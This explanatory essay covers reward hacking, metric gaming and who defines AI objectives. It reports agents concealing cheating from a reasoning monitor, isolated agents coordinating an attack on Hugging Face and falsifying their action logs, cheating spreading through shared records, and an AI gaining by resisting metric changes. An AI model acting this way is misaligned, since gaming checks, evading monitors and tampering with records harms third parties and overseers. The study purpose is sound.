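Checking an agent's reasoning can reveal cheating until the agent is also trained to pass the check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues used one model to read another's reasoning and detect cheating. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

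#### Learning how the scorer works

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a computer-security benchmark, and had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

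The agents had found a general way to produce passing answers within hours. They kept going because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had cheated. With a more accurate belief about the scorer, they could apparently have cheated straight away without attacking anyone. This false belief delayed the cheating but also led them to do much more harm.

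At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data also showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators checked contained entries that agents had falsified, all on a small scale.

#### Cheating that spreads

Vaid tested whether agents learn from each other to cheat, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a program could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, the rate depended heavily on what the record contained.

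| What agents saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat checked by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In the last row, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat went on to cheat themselves. This is worrying for anyone who relies on catching cheats, because a rejected cheat can still serve as an example to other agents.

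A single sentence about the metric could also start the cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not told this.

Some of the results were more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but only 12 cheated after one honest warning and 2 after two warnings. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of the agents cheated on the next problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest program could pass, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often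 agents cheat in ordinary work.

At least one similar case has occurred outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. After one agent found a flaw in the grader, a shared library automatically stored the fraudulent proofs that the grader had accepted. Other agents found them there while looking for good techniques, and the grader soon accepted the group's "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

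### When the record is worth money

People tamper with measurements too, and betting markets can make it profitable. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. According to Techdirt, people had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about Iranian strikes, and intercepted missiles didn't count. Fabian's report that a warhead had reached the ground therefore meant large winnings for some traders, while others lost their bets.

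Some of those who stood to lose asked Fabian to change the report, and then threatened him. In one message, the senders wrote that he would make them lose $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. An acquaintance offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to alter the story. Fabian refused. Servan-Schreiber mentions manipulated temperature readings and suspected insider trading on military operations as other recent scandals involving prediction markets.

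Falsifying the record is different from manipulating a price, because other traders can't profit by correcting it. If they expect someone to falsify the record, they will make money by predicting the false figure. In the bus example, the contract pays $1 for every 10 points of the metric, so it pays $10 more for each weekly injury missing from the records. A trader with 2,000 contracts on plan A would gain $20,000 for each one, and could offer part of that to the clerk. If everyone knew the clerk was corrupt, the market could forecast the clerk's figures perfectly.

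A larger market attracts more research, but it also increases the reward for tampering with the record. Hanson's argument that manipulators help by attracting informed traders doesn't apply to this tampering, since informed traders have no interest in whether the record is true. A city could limit how much people bet on a single official's figures, or settle the bets using several independent records.

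### A speed limit for AI

In late 2026 researchers disagreed about a measure meant to slow AI down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. He suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

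If a model gives every correct next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate human writing, and before reinforcement learning.

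Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) includes his objections.

One objection is that loss does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, which scored only 127. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that perplexity also barely changed between GPT-4 and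 GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

Kaplan also argued that companies could easily make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that text zero probability. A less obvious version might give 1% of words a probability of one in a billion and predict the other 99% as well as before. In the example above, this would raise the perplexity from 4 to about 4.9. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch the blatant tricks, but that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as a trick.

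Kaplan warned that the limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, limiting perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially if the limit leads companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

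Perplexity has been a useful research measure partly because researchers had no reason to make it look worse, but a limit would give them one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and the companies could improve the standard over time. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan would also track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. They disagree mostly about how much to rely on one number.

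### Defences

#### Using several measures

Independent measures of the same thing make tampering harder. Suppose the city counts injuries using the bus company's records, hospital admissions and a survey of passengers. Under plan C, these might show 1, 5 and 5 injuries. The average, 3.67, gives the plan a score of 533, and the median, 5, gives it 400. Plan A beats either score. The median is especially hard to corrupt, since changing one of the three figures can't move it outside the range of the other two.

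The city could also keep some of its checks secret. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining public and private tests with audits when organisations train a shared AI model without pooling their data. It also defines a metric's *manipulability* as the most a participant could add to the metric per unit of harm to welfare. Switching from plan A to plan C raises the metric by 200 points and lowers residents' welfare by 200, a ratio of 1. Traders in a market need to know what their contracts will pay for, but the city could publish a list of measures and draw one at random after the year ends.

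More measures of injuries won't reveal that the metric leaves out the outlying estates. Someone has to notice the omission, and the council then has to add the missing good to the metric.

#### Searching less hard

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop requiring the AI to pick the highest-scoring plan. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from the best-scoring part of a set of ordinary options. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the bus plans that human planners might produce would exploit the metric disastrously. An AI that picks the highest-scoring plan may well choose one of these. If it picks at random from the top 10%, the chance of a disaster is at most 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%, which it reaches only if all the disastrous plans score in the top 10%.

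The drawback is that the city usually gives up the best plan, and the risk adds up over many decisions. If each of 100 decisions had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, even a little information about people's preferences lets designers do better than an uninformed agent, if they limit the optimisation enough. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it.

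With a split design, the city can restrict the planner's search without making the forecasts less accurate. In a single network that both predicts and plans, it would be harder to limit planning without affecting prediction.

#### Judging the results afterwards

A commenter on *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* suggested that whoever set a goal should decide after the deadline whether it had been met, and could reject a result that met the goal's wording but not its intent. A parliament could then decline to count the extra childcare payments as growth.

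This would discourage gaming if the judge noticed it often enough. Suppose the judge scores plan C on actual injuries if they discover its reporting rule, so that the plan scores 400 if the judge notices and 800 if not. Traders will rate it below plan A's 600 if they think the judge has more than a 50% chance of noticing. If the judge scores any attempt to hide injuries as zero, a chance of more than 25% is enough.

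But traders and AI planners would then be optimising for the judge's opinion, and this favours harms that the judge can't see. The verdict depends on what the judge has found out, just as people's hindsight ratings of an AI depend on what they have found out. The judge may also have a stake in the verdict, or receive the kind of threats that Fabian did. Vaid's results suggest that rejecting one case of cheating won't stop others from copying it if they can see how it worked.

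#### Judging changes by today's metric

An optimiser might also raise its score by getting people to change the metric. Plan A scores 600 when an injury counts as 100 hours, but it would score 900 if the council stopped counting injuries. An AI whose reward depends on the metric in force at the end of the year could therefore gain 300 points by persuading the council to make that change. If the AI instead judges all future results by today's metric, plan A scores 600 whatever the council does later, so lobbying would not raise the score.

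But this can give the AI a reason to resist changes. Suppose that, under the new metric, the city would replace plan A with one that saved 1,000 hours and injured 8 people a week. The new plan scores only 200 by today's metric, 400 less than plan A, so the AI would gain 400 points by preventing the change, even if the council had good reasons for it. Developers could avoid this by having the AI plan as if the metric would never change. The AI would neither encourage nor resist a revision, but it would fail to prepare for one, and might recommend a ten-year contract just before the council changed its priorities.

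The traders' veto in Hanson's futarchy partly does the opposite, because it depends on next year's metric. This lets the government benefit from what representatives learn in the meantime, but it also gives people with a stake in the policy a reason to influence how the metric is defined next.

Using today's metric also doesn't protect the measurements. An AI that judges every future year by recorded injuries still gains 100 points whenever an injury goes unrecorded.

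## Who gets to define the measured objective?

When the bus council raised the value of avoiding an injury from 100 hours to 200, the city switched from plan A to plan B even though the forecasts hadn't changed. Anyone who controls that number, or the definition of an injury, can choose between the plans without mentioning either of them. A split design takes this kind of influence away from forecasters and gives it to the people who write, measure and amend the welfare metric. Hanson intends futarchy to be ideologically neutral, and thinks it could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending largely on what voters want. If he is right, most political disputes under futarchy would be about the metric.

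### Hanson's division of powers

In futarchy, elected representatives define the metric and independent agencies measure it. Hanson suggests that several agencies could collect similar data, with the median as the official figure. Markets choose policies, but they are not allowed to approve a proposal that substantially changes how the agencies measure welfare. Hanson is also wary of letting markets change the political process that defines the metric.

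Representatives would build the metric gradually, probably starting with GDP. Someone who wanted to change it would point to real or hypothetical choices where the new definition gives a better answer, and opponents would point to choices where the old one does. Representatives would then decide which errors were easier to accept. Hanson thinks this part of government could be slower and less expert than today's legislatures, if values change more slowly than beliefs about policy and take less expertise to judge.

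Representatives would still have a lot of power, even if courts stopped them from disguising policies as values. They could calculate welfare separately for each region, ethnic group or age group and choose how much weight each gets, which Hanson notes could amount to affirmative action or to discrimination. A government that feared a powerful group could appease it by giving more weight to the outcomes that group favours. The metric might then reflect a bargain between factions rather than a shared view of welfare.

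Access to the markets is another form of power. *Questions about Futarchy* (2005) objected that a $100,000 fee for proposing a policy would shut many people out. As a partial answer, Hanson's paper proposes starting with a very high fee, such as $10 million, and letting traders approve a second system with a $10,000 fee if they expect it to raise welfare. But traders would judge the lower fee by its effect on the metric, so they would have no reason to count the benefit to a group whose interests the metric ignores, even though that group would have the most to gain.

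### Would the rich have more say?

Critics often object that futarchy would amount to rule by the wealthy. In *Politics With Skin In The Game*, Sunil Suri argued that betting would erode the equality of one person, one vote, because rich people are more likely to take part. Futrelle (2026), in *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, adds that fortunes have grown since Hanson used Bill Gates as an example of someone without enough money to move a market for long. Gates was then worth about $70 billion, and Elon Musk is now worth more than $800 billion.

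Wealth can matter even if nobody tries to manipulate the price. Suppose all traders bet so as to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run. The price is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. If residents of an outlying estate have 10% of the money and think there is an 80% chance that plan A will raise injuries, while everyone else thinks the chance is 20%, the price is

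0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Hanson replies that rich people who bet without good information lose their money, so betting markets aren't opinion polls in which the rich get more votes. In this example, if injuries do rise, the residents' share of the money grows from 10% to 31%. That is a strong correction, but it comes too late for the first decision and works only if the losers don't top up their accounts from salaries and property. Hanson would allow a limit on how much each person can bet, which would help with both problems.

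In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson adds that people would vote on values as they do now, so the rich would gain no extra influence over them. Betting would replace some of the lobbying, think tanks and media campaigns through which elites already shape policy, and he sees no reason to expect them to have more influence than today. There isn't much evidence either way. But lobbyists would probably spend less on individual bills and much more on the definition of welfare, because a company that got a favourable term into the metric would benefit from it in every later decision. A company that wins a tax break today has to lobby again over the next law.

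### Can one metric cover what people want?

Suri also asked whether a public could agree on one value to work towards, and whether it should. Even a public that broadly agrees could end up with a strange metric because of how it votes. Suppose 60% of voters care most about living standards but split evenly between GDP and the poverty rate as the main measure. If the other 40% choose green space, green space wins with the most votes. If representatives instead include every popular measure, living standards count twice.

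Hanson replies that anyone whose choices are consistent must be trading all their values off on a single scale, whether they write it down or not. He adds that a proposal for better forecasting needn't solve the problem of ill-informed voting on values, as long as it doesn't make that problem worse. The second point seems fair. The first is correct as decision theory, but legislatures aren't consistent, and their inconsistency has some advantages. A group that loses on transport this year may win on housing the next, while a group that loses the vote on the metric could lose on both.

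Another objection is that the metric would leave out things that are hard to measure, as when teachers paid for test scores neglect everything else. Hanson argues that the comparison is misleading. Schools have reason to leave out noisy measures because teachers dislike having their pay depend on them and nobody can see how much effort teachers make. Traders are nearly risk-neutral and don't have to make any such effort, so a futarchy could include even very rough measures. For example, the metric could use the median of several independent commissions' rankings of the beauty and comfort of city centres around the world.

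This works if the commissions' errors are random. If the commissions consistently prefer grand squares to quiet streets, the city will get grand squares, and the unelected commissioners will be helping to define the metric.

### Why no neutral formula settles it

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some important decisions experts cannot find a formula fair enough for everyone to accept, because none exists. The argument draws on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Such comparisons matter for a hospital's AI system that divides money between fertility treatment and extending lives, or for a city planning a new district.

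One of the theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles:

- *Quality:* there is some population of very happy people that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- *Dominance addition:* making everyone better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion:* if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for all of them to share a level in between, even one only slightly above the bottom.
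- *Egalitarian dominance:* if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is equally well off, and better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.

Each principle sounds reasonable, but together they lead in a circle. Suppose a welfare level of 100 means an excellent life and levels of 1 to 3 mean a life barely worth living.

| World | Who lives in it | Compared with the world above |
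|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at 100 | |
| 2 | The same 1,000 at 101, and 99,000 more at 1 | At least as good, by dominance addition |
| 3 | 100,000 people at 2 | At least as good, by inequality aversion |
| 4 | 100,000 people at 3 | Better, by egalitarian dominance |

World 4 must therefore be better than world 1. But everyone in world 4 has a life barely worth living, so by the quality principle world 1 is at least as good as world 4. Both can't be true. (If 1,000 people at 100 aren't enough to satisfy the quality principle, a larger or happier population can take their place, with more people added in world 2 if necessary.)

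Any metric that scores each world must break at least one of the principles. Total welfare is 100,000 in world 1 and 300,000 in world 4, so a metric based on the total breaks the quality principle. Average welfare falls from 100 in world 1 to 2 in world 2, so a metric based on the average breaks dominance addition. An economist who recommends either metric as a technical matter is also choosing which principle to give up.

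Mixing total and average welfare doesn't avoid the choice between them. Suppose the score is total welfare plus 1,000 times average welfare. In a town of 1,000 people, the two parts count equally. In a country of a billion, the total counts a million times as much, so the average hardly affects the score. Eckersley also points out that learning the objective from human feedback won't help if the result is still a single ranking of outcomes.

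Some philosophers accept one of the uncomfortable conclusions, usually that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. They may be right, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into powerful systems while people disagree so much about it.

The council can ignore the theorem because a bus timetable barely affects who will exist. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites impossibility results on fairness in risk scores, but that broader claim is a conjecture. The theorem shows that someone has to decide which principle to break, not that all metrics are equally good. Hanson suspects that births and migration would be among the hardest things to handle in a definition of welfare.

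### Leaving the objective partly undecided

Eckersley proposes that we stop giving high-stakes systems a complete ranking of outcomes. In one version, the objective is *partially ordered*, meaning it ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others undecided. Eckersley proved that at least two of the comparisons in the circle must stay undecided. If only the comparison between worlds 1 and 4 were left open, an AI that accepted the three steps from world 1 to world 4 would still have to conclude that world 4 is better.

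In the other version, the AI gives each ranking a probability. Every complete ranking of the four worlds breaks at least one of the four principles, so the chances of breaking each one must add up to at least 100%. At least one principle therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For a circle with *n* steps, that minimum is 1/*n*.

A partial ordering can be useful when people disagree. Suppose the councillors' values for avoiding an injury range from 100 to 200 hours. Plans A and B tie at 150, so the council can't rank them. But a plan D that saved 750 hours with 1 injury would beat both at every value in that range, so the AI could recommend it without the councillors having to agree on a value.

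When there is no plan D, the AI still has to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, and looking harder for a clearly better option, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing leaves the old timetable in place, which may injure people too. A system that assigns probabilities could choose the option most likely to be best if its lead over the second is large enough, and otherwise ask for help. Someone has to set the required lead, and the smaller it is, the more the AI decides without its supervisors.

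An AI that can't rank two plans can also end up with a worse version of the one it started with. It might switch from plan A, which saves 900 hours, to plan B, and later from B to a version of A that saves only 890 hours, because it can't rank B against either version. Each switch seems acceptable, but the city loses 10 hours for nothing. The AI could avoid this by remembering the options it gave up and refusing to end with something clearly worse than one of them.

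Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower people, unless those people threaten a wide range of goals. That exception may be too large. Money and computing power are useful for nearly any goal, so an AI might seek them whichever of its possible goals is right. People who can switch it off also threaten all of those goals.

Uncertainty leaves open the question of who decides, but it moves some of the decisions from the people who write the objective to the people the AI consults later, who at least know which case they are deciding.

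### Three recent proposals

Researchers continue to propose objectives for AI. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) would measure how well people's lives are going. Heitzig and Potham would measure people's power to achieve possible goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use *thick models of value*, which record why something matters to people as well as what they choose.

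| Proposal | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | Physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being | The weights, and any separate measure of political freedom |
| Human power | How many goals people could achieve | Which goals they actually have, and the welfare of animals |
| Thick models of value | Values, shared norms and the reasons behind them | A number for trading one value off against another |

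Ruan and colleagues would combine the six kinds of well-being into a weighted sum and divide the change in that sum by its cost to get a "return on flourishing". They leave the weights to society and say the framework is not ready to serve as an AI's reward. Even with equal weights, the choice of average can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy leads to scores of 9 on five kinds of well-being and 1 on the sixth, while another leads to 7 on all six. The first has the higher ordinary average, 7.7 against 7, but the lower geometric mean (the sixth root of the product of the scores), 6.2 against 7. A benchmark that Ruan and colleagues cite uses the geometric mean to stop a high score in one area from hiding a failure in another. They also want safeguards against such failures, and somebody would have to decide how low a score must be to trigger them.

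The data can be ambiguous too. Ruan and colleagues point out that more people using mental-health services could mean that distress is rising or that help has become easier to get.

Heitzig and Potham's measure treats every possible goal as equally important. The ability to keep one's children safe adds no more to a person's power than an equal ability to own a red car. How the designers divide up the list of goals therefore matters a great deal, since splitting one goal into ten makes it count for more.

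Heitzig and Potham's formula also gives an odd result when used to compare populations of different sizes. With the inequality setting at 1, it sums 2^(−bits) across people, using each person's bits of power, then takes −log₂ of the total. Two people with 2 bits each score −log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = 1. Adding a third person with 2 bits lowers the score to 0.42. Every new person with limited power lowers the score, however good their life is, so the formula violates the dominance addition principle. Heitzig and Potham wrote it for a given group of people, where this problem doesn't arise, but an AI that influenced birth rates would need a different rule.

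Edelman and colleagues reject the idea that choices reveal values, because someone may scroll through social media for hours out of addiction. They also criticise written principles, which can be too vague to guide an AI in a new situation. In one of their examples, an assistant asked about health works out that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. Such an approach could prevent mistakes, but somebody has to decide which of a person's wishes are values and which are fads, tastes or addictions, and a company could use that power to overrule its users. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

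### Who writes the principles for AI today?

For most AI assistants, the developer defines the objective. OpenAI publishes its principles in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its own in a constitution for Claude. The same company usually writes the principles, trains the model on them, tests whether the model follows them, and revises them when it chooses. Hanson would give these jobs to a legislature and independent agencies. Users who dislike a principle can complain or switch to a competitor, but they can't vote on it.

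Developers have experimented with asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 US adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept the statements that had broad support in both opinion groups that the software identified.

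About half the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each document. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

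This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the public was in charge, because the organisers removed some statements, merged duplicates and reworded the rest as training instructions. Requiring support from both groups also left out the most disputed questions, where it matters most who decides, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty.

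In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in a project it called collective alignment. Participants ranked several possible responses to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, and OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed with the document. Where they differed, OpenAI made the final decision, adopting some changes and declining or postponing others. The project produced a revised document rather than two models to compare, so it is harder to tell how much the input changed what users see.

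#### The case for citizens' assemblies

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of randomly chosen residents who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Ireland convened one with 99 members in 2016. The assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

An assembly would suit a split design because its members could question the forecasters about what each value would lead to before settling on a number. Someone voting on short statements online has little chance to do this. Random selection also makes it harder for a company or party to choose sympathetic members.

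However, assemblies are slow, and the organisers choose the experts and the questions. They are also small. If the public is evenly divided, the share of 99 random members on one side will typically differ from half by about 5 percentage points, so a narrow vote is weak evidence of what the public would have decided. A national assembly would also have a weak claim to speak for users in other countries. Finally, an assembly's recommendations matter only if someone has to act on them. In Ireland, voters made the final decision, but a company that convenes an assembly can usually ignore it.

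### Who can change the metric later?

Making a metric easy to change lets people correct mistakes in its definition, but it also gives everyone a reason to keep fighting over it. Hanson would let representatives change the definition of welfare at any time, but agencies would have to keep publishing figures under every old definition used in unsettled bets. For a bet on welfare over the indefinite future, they would have to publish those figures forever.

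Hanson therefore suggests a rolling definition:

Total welfare now = this year's welfare + weight × total welfare as officially defined next year

This is easier to run, and it lets later generations correct the metric, but traders are then partly betting on politics. By this measure, a bridge that takes thirty years to pay off is worth building only if future legislatures still value what it provides. Hanson's alternative is to fix the definition for twenty years and use whatever definition is in force after that, which makes bets more predictable but leaves errors in place for longer.

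AI developers are at the other extreme, since they can revise their principles whenever they like. Edelman and colleagues would welcome the quick corrections this allows, because laws can take years to catch up with technology. But a city that relies on an assistant to plan its buses might still want advance notice of any revision, a record of what changed, and the right to keep the old version until the council has reviewed the new one.

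### People and animals without a vote

Many of the people affected by a metric, such as foreigners, can't vote on it or on the weight it gives their welfare. Hanson suggests, as an illustration, a weight of 10% for any person anywhere, and 50% for allies, possible children, and likely immigrants and emigrants. Suppose a policy would raise the welfare of 10 million citizens by 1 unit each and lower that of 50 million foreigners by 1.5 units each. With a weight of 10% for the foreigners, the metric rises by 10 − 0.1 × 75 = 2.5 million, and the policy passes. If they were allies, with a weight of 50%, the metric would fall by 27.5 million and the policy would fail.

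The discount rate similarly determines how much future generations count. At 3% a year, a unit of welfare a century from now counts for about 5% of a unit today, and at 1% it counts for 37%. Traders in betting markets would also ignore outcomes in which everyone dies, because nobody could collect on the bet. Hanson proposes that agencies estimate how much risk of destruction the country has run so far and subtract something for it from the official figure, even if the disaster never came. The agencies would then be making a forecast that nobody could easily check.

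*Reimagining Democracy* (2025) asks whether future generations, animals and ecosystems should have a voice, and whether every voice should count equally. Governments could lower the voting age to include more children, but animals and unborn people will always depend on someone else to speak for them. Ruan and colleagues include the survival of non-human life in planetary well-being, and Hanson would let representatives give animals a weight. In either case, voters who benefit from cheap meat would help decide how much animal suffering counts.

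Rights offer some protection that doesn't depend on a weight. *Reimagining Democracy* notes that children too young to vote have rights, and so do some other species. If the law guarantees every child a way to get to school, a court can reject a timetable that leaves the children on an outlying estate without a bus, no matter how many hours it saves everyone else, though an adult would have to bring the case for them.
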